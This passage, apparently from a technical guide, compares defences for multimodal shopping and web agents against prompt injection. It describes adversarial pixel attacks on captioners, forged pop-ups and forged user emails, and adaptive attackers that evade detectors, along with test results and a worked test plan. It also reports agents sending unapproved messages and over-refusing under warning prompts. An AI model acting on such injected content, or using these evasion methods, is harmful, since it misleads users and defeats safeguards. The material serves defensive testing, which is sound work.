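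Halting also removes the main way in which a checker can increase attack success. If $a$ is again the share of adversarial first attempts and $r_a$ the share of those that the checker rejects, ending the run after a rejection gives a final rate of

$$a(1-r_a),$$

which can't exceed $a$. Even an attacker who fully controls the verdicts can only bring the rate back to what it would be without a checker. A retry has no such ceiling.

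We can apply this to the reflexion agent of Wu and colleagues, whose rate without an evaluator was 31%. If rejections had ended the run rather than led to retries, the final rate would have been 18% instead of 25% with a clean evaluator, and 21% instead of 36% with an attacked one.

These figures hold only if a rejected attempt has no lasting effect. On a live site, the check therefore has to come before any action that is hard to undo.

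Halting also leaves more of the user's tasks unfinished. If a checker rejects one good attempt in five, an agent that completes 74% of its tasks will complete only 59%. An attacker who just wants to disrupt the agent could try to trigger rejections. Returning control to the user, as Google's critic in Chrome does after repeated failures, limits the damage but leaves the user to work out what went wrong.

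### Four questions for an assessor

The author synthesized the following questions and the answers in the table from this evidence. They do not appear as a set in any of the studies.

1. Does the checker read content that the attacker controls?
2. Does it share the core model's weaknesses?
3. What happens after a rejection?
4. Did the attacker design the attack with the checker in mind?

| Study and type of reflection | Reads attacker's content | Shares weaknesses | After a rejection | Attack designed for it | Effect on attack success |
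|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, evaluator with true captions | No | Probably | One retry | No | 31% to 25% |
| Wu and colleagues, evaluator with false captions | Yes | Probably | One retry | No | 31% to 36% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Reflexion | Probably | Probably | Retry | No | Lower than ReAct in most tests, mixed against Plan-and-Solve |
| Zhaohui Wang, self-check prompt | Yes | Yes | Model revises its answer | No | None to large, in small samples |
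| Zhaohui Wang, separate check | Only through the answer | Mostly | Unclear | No | 54% to 31% |
| Wang, Lou and colleagues, summarising cases as rules | Yes | Yes | No verdict to act on | Yes | Up 7 to 18 points |
| Wang, Lou and colleagues, debate | Yes | Unclear | Agent doesn't store the rule | No | 59% to 29% in maths |
| Wu, Xiang and colleagues, longer reasoning | Yes | Yes | Model reconsiders | No | Mostly down, but up with tool calls |
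| Wang, Li and colleagues, trained reflection | Yes | Less after training | Model picks another action | In one test | 17% to 1% (Qwen3-8B), but 17% against the adaptive attacker |

The first question explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Debate and trained reflection both reduced attack success despite exposure to the attacker's content. Both changed the judge, either by having other agents make the judgement or by having the model learn from its own failures. The self-check prompt changed neither the input nor the judge, and its results were the least consistent.

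The first two questions interact. A checker that doesn't see the seller's photo can't be fooled by it directly, but it also lacks the best evidence that a caption is false. Photos altered to fool LLaVA rarely fooled GPT-4V when it received them alone. A checker that runs on a different model from the captioner and receives the photo alone could therefore catch many false captions, as long as the attacker altered the photo to fool only the captioner. An attacker who knows about the checker could try to fool both models with the same photo. No study in the table tests this arrangement, so a builder who wants to use it would have to test it.

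The fourth column of answers is the weakest part of the evidence. Most of these attacks were not designed for the checker they faced, so the benefits in the table are probably closer to the best case than to the benefits against a determined attacker, and the harms may be understated.

How much a checker can help also depends on the core model. Many of the models in the table are old, and some newer ones rarely follow planted instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that tested 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and a model's family and training mattered more than its raw capability.

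If a core model follows an attack 2% of the time, a checker that catches every attack lowers that rate by only two percentage points, while false rejections still affect every user. A bad checker could raise the rate by more than that. When Wu and colleagues attacked only the evaluator, the agent achieved the attacker's goal in 8% of tasks. A builder who pairs a strong core model with an older, cheaper evaluator could see a similar rate if the core model follows the evaluator's advice as readily as GPT-4o did. In that case, a checker that can only stop an action is safer than one that can also direct the core model's next step.

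## Choosing defences and testing them

A builder can try to stop an image attack at the image, at the caption, inside the core model or at the action. Wu and colleagues tested their GPT-4o agent under the captioner attack with four defences that required no training.

| Defence | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Warning in the system prompt | No improvement |
| Order to stop on noticing a conflict or an injected instruction | No improvement |
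| Paraphrasing the untrusted text | 27.5% |
| Captioning each image again with the core model | Near zero |

Only the last defence made a clear difference, and it needs the most resources to run. Other researchers have retrained the captioner or the core model instead.

### Making the captioner harder to fool

The captioner attack uses tiny pixel changes to push the output of the captioner's image encoder a long way from its proper value. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained the encoder to resist that push. Their method, FARE, looks for an encoder $\phi$ that minimises

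$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\left\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

where $\phi_0$ is the original encoder. At each training step, an attack finds the pixel change $\delta$ that moves the output furthest from the original encoder's output for the clean picture. The training then adjusts the new encoder to reduce that distance. It needs no captions or labels. The new encoder also stays close to the old one on clean pictures, so a builder can put it into an existing captioner without retraining the rest.

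That convenience limits the protection, according to *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, because an encoder that has to imitate the original keeps much of its weakness. The paper compared FARE and a similar method, Sim-CLIP, with AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder exposed to attacks throughout its initial training on web images and text. It used LLaVA as the captioner in every case and scored the captions with CIDEr, which is higher when captions share more phrases with human-written ones.

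| Encoder | Caption score, clean images | Caption score, strongest attack at 8/255 | Accuracy on questions about text in clean photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 42.9% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 31.0% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 24.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 39.0% |

The two drop-in encoders reduce a shopping agent's performance more than their caption scores suggest, because they are much worse at reading labels and packaging. AdvXLCLIP-L reduces it less, but the builder has to train the captioner to work with it.

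The attack in the table is only meant to degrade the caption. The paper also tested attacks meant to make the model output a caption the attacker chose. At this pixel limit, FARE mostly failed that test and models built on AdvXLCLIP-L largely passed, but the test used only 25 images with three target captions each.

Training the whole captioner against attacks is no substitute for a robust encoder. When LLaVA kept its original encoder, this training cut its clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under the strongest attack was about zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same kind of training raised the score under attack slightly, from 41.6 to 43.5. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) also combines adversarial training of the encoder with adversarial training of the full model. Attacks on the resulting model tended to produce interpretable changes, which would make the attacks easier for a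 moderator to notice. Improvements to the drop-in approach have been smaller. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports an average caption score 1.8 points higher than FARE's at 8/255.

Adding random noise to each image before the captioner receives it takes much less computation. The noise barely affects an ordinary picture but disrupts an attacker's finely tuned pixel changes. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness*, adding noise raised LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the hardened encoders, even when the attacker accounted for the noise by calculating the pixel changes over many noisy copies of the image. These gains don't extend to a fully adaptive attacker with white-box access.

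All these tests used single images, and their highest pixel limit was half that of Wu and colleagues. Before relying on a hardened captioner, a builder should test it with attacks that have a pixel limit of 16/256 and try to produce the kinds of caption that would hijack the agent.

### Rewriting or checking the caption

Paraphrasing aims to break up wording that an attacker has chosen to mislead a model. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the untrusted text before the core model received it. The attack success rate fell from 31% to 27.5%, a difference of seven tasks out of 200, which could easily be chance. A faithful paraphrase would preserve a false price, so there is little reason to expect much protection against illusioning.

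In the consistency check, the core model receives each image separately and writes its own caption, which replaces the original if the two disagree. This brought the captioner attack's success rate close to zero because pixel changes designed for LLaVA rarely work on GPT-4o.

An attacker who knows about the check can target GPT-4o instead. In the earlier self-captioning tests, the CLIP attack corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's own captions, so Wu and colleagues put the upper limit on a determined attacker's success rate at 38%. That is higher than the 31% the agent started with, so the check isn't guaranteed to improve on it. The actual rate would probably be nearer to 19%, the rate at which the CLIP attack hijacked the self-captioning agent. Newer transfer attacks might raise both the 38% and the 19%.

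The check also needs many more model calls. Without it, the agent makes one call to the core model per step. On a page with 11 images, the first step takes 12 calls, and on a page with 20 images it takes 21. Suppose a task involves five pages with 20 images each and two steps on each page:

| Agent | Calls to the core model |
|---|---|
| No check | 10 |
| Check, storing each caption for reuse | 110 |
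| Check, captioning again at every step | 210 |

A call with one small photo costs less than a call with a full screenshot, so the bill won't rise elevenfold. The calls can also run in parallel, which limits the delay. But builders chose small captioners to avoid this expense.

Once the core model captions every image, the small captioner is nearly redundant. Its caption adds almost nothing when the two models agree, and the agent discards it when they disagree. The builder could remove the small captioner and lose only the warning that a disagreement provides.

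A version that makes fewer calls would check only the item the agent is about to buy or recommend, adding one call per decision. It would catch a false description of the chosen item, but not a caption that had already led the agent to reject a good item. Wu and colleagues didn't test this version.

### Telling the core model what to ignore

Wu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to trust the picture over the text when they conflicted and to ignore adversarial instructions, but these warnings failed. A similar prompt did better in *MMA-SafetyBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models with deceptive interface elements such as forged system alerts. Prompting the models to put safety first lowered attack success without eliminating it.

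The type of attack may explain some of the difference. A prompt can easily describe a forged alert or a request for a password. A false caption is harder to describe because it looks like other captions. The core model also may not be able to make out the small photo that contradicts it.

A prompt can also set a limit that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave email assistants threads that combined an authorised task with an external message the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.4 sent the unapproved message in 34% of 100 scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that external messages needed sign-off, the rates fell to zero and 12% respectively. The test included no attacks, so it shows only that a clear limit reduces mistakes made when no one is attacking.

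Instruction ranking trains the model on conflicts between the user's request and instructions in less trusted content, so that it learns to follow the user. In a compound agent, captions, extracted text and anything else derived from a page should rank below the user's request, even though the agent's own software adds them to the prompt.

Wu and colleagues' "best guess" is that this training explains why attacks succeeded less often against GPT-4o (31%) than against GPT-4V (67%). OpenAI changed much else between the two models, and nobody compared versions of one model with and without the training. Ranking instructions also helps little when a caption contains only a false fact and no instruction.

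Two open methods, StruQ and SecAlign, pursue the same goal. StruQ separates instructions from data with reserved delimiters, and SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that follow the legitimate instruction. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of defences that attackers who optimise against the trained model bypass both.

This training can even make an agent worse at judging what the user has authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked an assistant only to summarise emails, some of which claimed that the user had already approved a reply. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of those emails, while the SecAlign version of the same model replied to 88.2%. On emails with cruder injections, neither model sent anything, but the SecAlign version flagged only 54.6% as suspicious, compared with 89.8% for the original. A builder who relies on the agent's own reports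 to discover attacks should measure how much the training reduces flagging.

Training a model to stay on task has a related weakness. In *LaSM* (2026), Qwen2-VL-7B resisted only 15.9% of pop-up attacks after preference training of this kind, apparently because the pop-ups looked like part of the task.

### Training on attacks through text and screenshots

Many web agents receive both a screenshot and a text outline of a page, so a change to the page's code can put the same false content in both. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, measured how much each channel contributes. They had a language model add false forms and notices to web pages to make an agent, Gemma 3 27B, reveal private data. They altered the text, the screenshot or both, with 1,000 runs for each condition. The agent leaked data in 24.1% of runs when only the text was altered,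 34.4% when only the screenshot was, and 35.7% when both were. Training only on text attacks would therefore miss the more effective channel.

They trained a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, in three stages:

1. It imitated successful runs by the 27B model, both as the agent and as the attacker.
2. It learned to take the correct action on an attacked page, using reasoning that stuck to the task and never mentioned the attack.
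3. It played both sides against itself. The agent earned a reward only for finishing the task without leaking data, so refusing to act didn't pay.

They then tested it on tasks it hadn't trained on, with the 27B model as a fixed attacker. MiniWob++ is a benchmark of short, simple web tasks.

| Agent | VisualWebArena: leaked data | Finished safely | MiniWob++: leaked data | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
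| Untrained | 41.2% | 6.2% | 18.9% | 14.0% |
| Warning prompt only | 8.2% | 3.1% | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| Trained | 21.4% | 10.2% | 10.8% | 25.7% |
| Trained, with warning prompt | 7.2% | 8.2% | 4.5% | 25.0% |

Training nearly halved leaks on VisualWebArena, and about three-quarters of the drop came in the third stage. After the first two stages, the agent still leaked data 36.7% of the time.

The warning prompt reduced leaks more than the training did. Liu and colleagues argue that the prompt made the agent avoid acting altogether, which they call "refusal collapse". Their evidence for this on VisualWebArena amounts to about three tasks, since the standard errors imply roughly 100 runs per figure. But on MiniWob++ the prompt slightly raised the completion rate. The case for training is stronger on MiniWob++, where the trained agent finished far more tasks than the prompted one. Combining the prompt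 with training gave the fewest leaks on both benchmarks.

These results are hard to apply to a shopping agent. Leaked data was the only harm measured, the attacks used visible page elements rather than altered pixels, and even the trained agent finished only a tenth of the VisualWebArena tasks. The attacker could also add elements anywhere on a page, which a seller can't do.

Hashmi and colleagues trained an agent and an attacker against each other on pages that another model simulated, while a third model kept writing new tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. Their agent, Qwen3.5-4B, used only text. On 150 form-filling tasks, training raised its completion rate from 74.9% to 81.3% when it was not under attack. The rate rose from 48.1% to 57.5% against attackers from its own training, and from 23.0% to 30.7% against Kimi-K3, a stronger model it had never faced. The improvement carried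 over to a new attacker, but the trained agent still failed more than two-thirds of the tasks when Kimi-K3 attacked.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tests defences against an attacker who knows how they work. The benchmark places pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. The pop-ups look like routine messages, such as a request to sign in again, and the screenshot doesn't show where their buttons lead. An attack succeeds if the agent downloads a file, types into a false sign-in page or grants a permission before the defence intervenes.

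The adaptive attacker had a description of the defence but not its weights. It could revise the pop-up's wording and appearance for up to ten rounds, based on how the defence responded. Zhang and colleagues then ran the selected page three more times, so a single lucky run didn't count as a success.

The tests covered 11 defences on a browser-use agent, which receives screenshots and a list of page elements, and ten on a computer-use agent, which receives only screenshots. Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B. The table shows the defences that made a difference, with two others for comparison.

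| Defence | Browser-use, fixed attack | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed attack | Computer-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| SnapGuard, scans screenshots | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, checks each proposed action | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD, adds worked examples to the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B, scans page content | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
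| WASP warning prompt | 93.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.7% |

Across all the defences, the adaptive attack succeeded about 92% of the time on both agents. That average understates the effect of adaptation, because most of the defences had hardly reduced the fixed attack's success. The effect is clearest with SnapGuard, where nearly all the alarms came from a measure of image complexity that the plain test pages happened to trigger. The attacker soon found pages that didn't trigger it.

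Some of the smaller increases probably come from more persuasive pop-ups rather than from evasion. One simple detector had never raised an alarm on the fixed pages, so there was nothing to evade, yet attack success against it rose from 89.3% to 95.6% on the browser-use agent.

The attacks also transferred to other core models. Zhang and colleagues refined pages against Qwen, then tried them on two other models under the same defences. Against browser-use agents, the attacks succeeded on average 84.1% of the time with Gemma 4 12B and 94.7% with Muse Glimmer 30B. Against computer-use agents, the averages were 92.2% and 83.9% respectively. Keeping outsiders from querying an agent is therefore weak protection if they can refine their attacks on a similar one.

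When Zhang and colleagues retrained the WARD-2B detector on their attack pages, the fixed attack's success rate fell to zero. But the share of harmless pop-ups that the detector flagged rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for the browser-use agent and from 1.1% to 38.9% for the computer-use agent. The paper doesn't report how the retrained detector did against an attacker who adapted again. DeAction did better than most defences, but it stopped the browser-use agent in 43 of 60 runs on pages with no attack.

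These results apply to small open core models and visible pop-ups. Zhang and colleagues excluded pixel changes, so the benchmark doesn't measure defences against the captioner attack.

### When an attack looks the same as an honest page

Better training can't settle every case, because some attacks give the agent the same information as a legitimate request. Suppose a listing says a motorbike has done 20,000 miles. In one world the claim is true, and the agent should recommend the bike. In another the seller has invented the number, and the agent shouldn't. If everything the agent receives is identical in both worlds, it must recommend the bike with the same probability $p$ in each. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian put the trade-off as

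$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{acts on the attack}}+\underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{blocks the honest case}}=1.$$

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of one half or more. Making the agent more suspicious reduces one error only by increasing the other.

The builder can still choose the cheaper error. Let $q$ be the share of such cases that are attacks, $H$ the harm from acting on one and $B$ the cost of blocking an honest case. The average cost is

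$$qpH+(1-q)(1-p)B,$$

which is lowest when the agent always acts or always blocks, depending on whether $qH$ is smaller than $(1-q)B$. If one claim in 100 is false and a bad purchase costs 50 times as much as a needless interruption, the agent should go ahead. If it costs 200 times as much, the agent should stop.

The theorem applies only to agents that face such a pair of cases. It doesn't prove that every agent will, so the paper's title claims more than the theorem establishes. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do expect such cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy.

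Independent verification can help an agent distinguish true claims from false ones by giving it information that differs between the two cases. A text-only core model that receives the caption "a pot with five plants" can't determine whether the caption is true or the result of an attack, but a second model that examines the photo often can. A photo can't confirm a motorbike's mileage, so the agent would need an inspection record or another source outside the seller's control.

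Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own attacks show how important verification is. Their automated attacker wrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, revising them after each failure, and got it to send an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The unrevised emails had succeeded in under 1%. The most common tactic was to include a forged earlier message from the user. If the assistant could check who had written that message, it wouldn't have to judge how convincing it looked.

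Besides cryptographic proof of a sender's identity, suggested defences include checking claims against external records and asking the user. Each defence covers only some claims, so an attacker can switch to a claim it doesn't cover. Builders should therefore start by verifying the facts that high-stakes actions depend on, such as the price at checkout and the identity of whoever receives money or data.

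### A worked test plan

A hypothetical shopping agent has a commercial core model that accepts images, an open-weight captioner, and an evaluator that can send an attempt back once with a critique. Its builder wants to know whether the captioner and the evaluator are worth keeping.

The test compares five configurations: the full agent, the agent without its captioner, the agent without its evaluator, the agent without either, and the agent without its captioner but with an evaluator that can only stop it before it acts. All five use the same tasks and starting pages in a test copy of the shop.

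**Attacks.** Each component needs an attack designed for it:

| Target | Attack | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner | Pixel changes calculated with its weights, limit 16/256 | Share of captions that carry the attacker's claim |
| Core model | A recent transfer attack on the photo and, separately, text in the listing | Share of first attempts that serve the attacker |
| Evaluator | Listing text and captions written to sway its verdict or critique | Wrong verdicts and harmful critiques |
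| Whole agent | One listing designed to mislead every part that receives it | Final ASR |

A 10,000-step attack on a captioner takes about two hours per image on an A100 graphics processor, according to the *Robust CLIP* code page. Attacking 500 photos would take about 1,000 hours. The tester could instead attack 50 photos, in about 100 hours, and insert false captions directly for the other tasks. If the attack succeeds on 46 of the 50 photos, its true success rate is probably between 81% and 97%. The tasks with inserted captions show what would happen if the attack always succeeded.

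For each configuration, the tester refines the attacks over ten rounds on a separate set of practice tasks and picks the strongest. The system in *MUZZLE* can automate this search in a sandbox. The tester must measure the final success rate on new tasks, because an attack usually looks better on the tasks used to select it.

**Sample size.** The builder decides in advance that a difference of five points matters. If $u+w$ is the share of tasks on which two configurations have different outcomes and $d$ is the difference to detect, a paired test with an 80% chance of detecting it needs about

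$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,(u+w)}{d^2}$$

tasks. With different outcomes on 15% of tasks, that is about 470, so the builder uses 500. Running five configurations with and without an attack takes 5,000 runs, and repeating them would narrow the margins.

A smaller test could easily mislead. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 runs when an agent received only a text outline and in 11 of 105 when it also received screenshots. The difference of about two points isn't significant, but its 95% margin of error is about eight points either way, so screenshots could have raised the success rate by nearly ten points without the test detecting it.

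**Results and decisions.** Suppose the tests give these invented results:

| Configuration | Benign success rate | ASR, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner and evaluator with retry | 78% | 24% |
| Evaluator with retry only | 77% | 13% |
| Captioner only | 76% | 19% |
| Neither | 75% | 9% |
| Evaluator that can only stop | 71% | 6% |

Removing the captioner from the full agent lowers benign success by one point. If outcomes with and without it differ on 10% of tasks, the margin of error is 2.8 points, so the captioner adds at most about four points, less than the five that matter. Removing it also lowers the ASR by 11 points, so the builder should remove it. Keeping it would be justified only if the whole range of likely gains were above five points, as it would be for a gain like GPT-4V's 22 points in 2024. The builder would then test a hardened encoder and the consistency check.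 If the range included five points, the builder would need more runs before deciding.

Without the captioner, the evaluator with retry raises benign success by two points, which could be chance. It raises the attack success rate by four points, with a margin of error of 2.7 points if outcomes again differ on 10% of tasks. The builder should therefore remove the retry.

The decision is harder for the evaluator that can only stop, because it prevents three hijacks per 100 attacked tasks but spoils four of every 100 ordinary ones. If one task in 1,000 is attacked, then over 100,000 tasks it prevents three hijacks and spoils about 4,000 ordinary ones. It is worth keeping only if a hijack does more than about 1,300 times as much harm as an unfinished task. That is unlikely for a wrong flowerpot but possible for a large payment, so the builder might run the evaluator only before payments above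 a certain amount.
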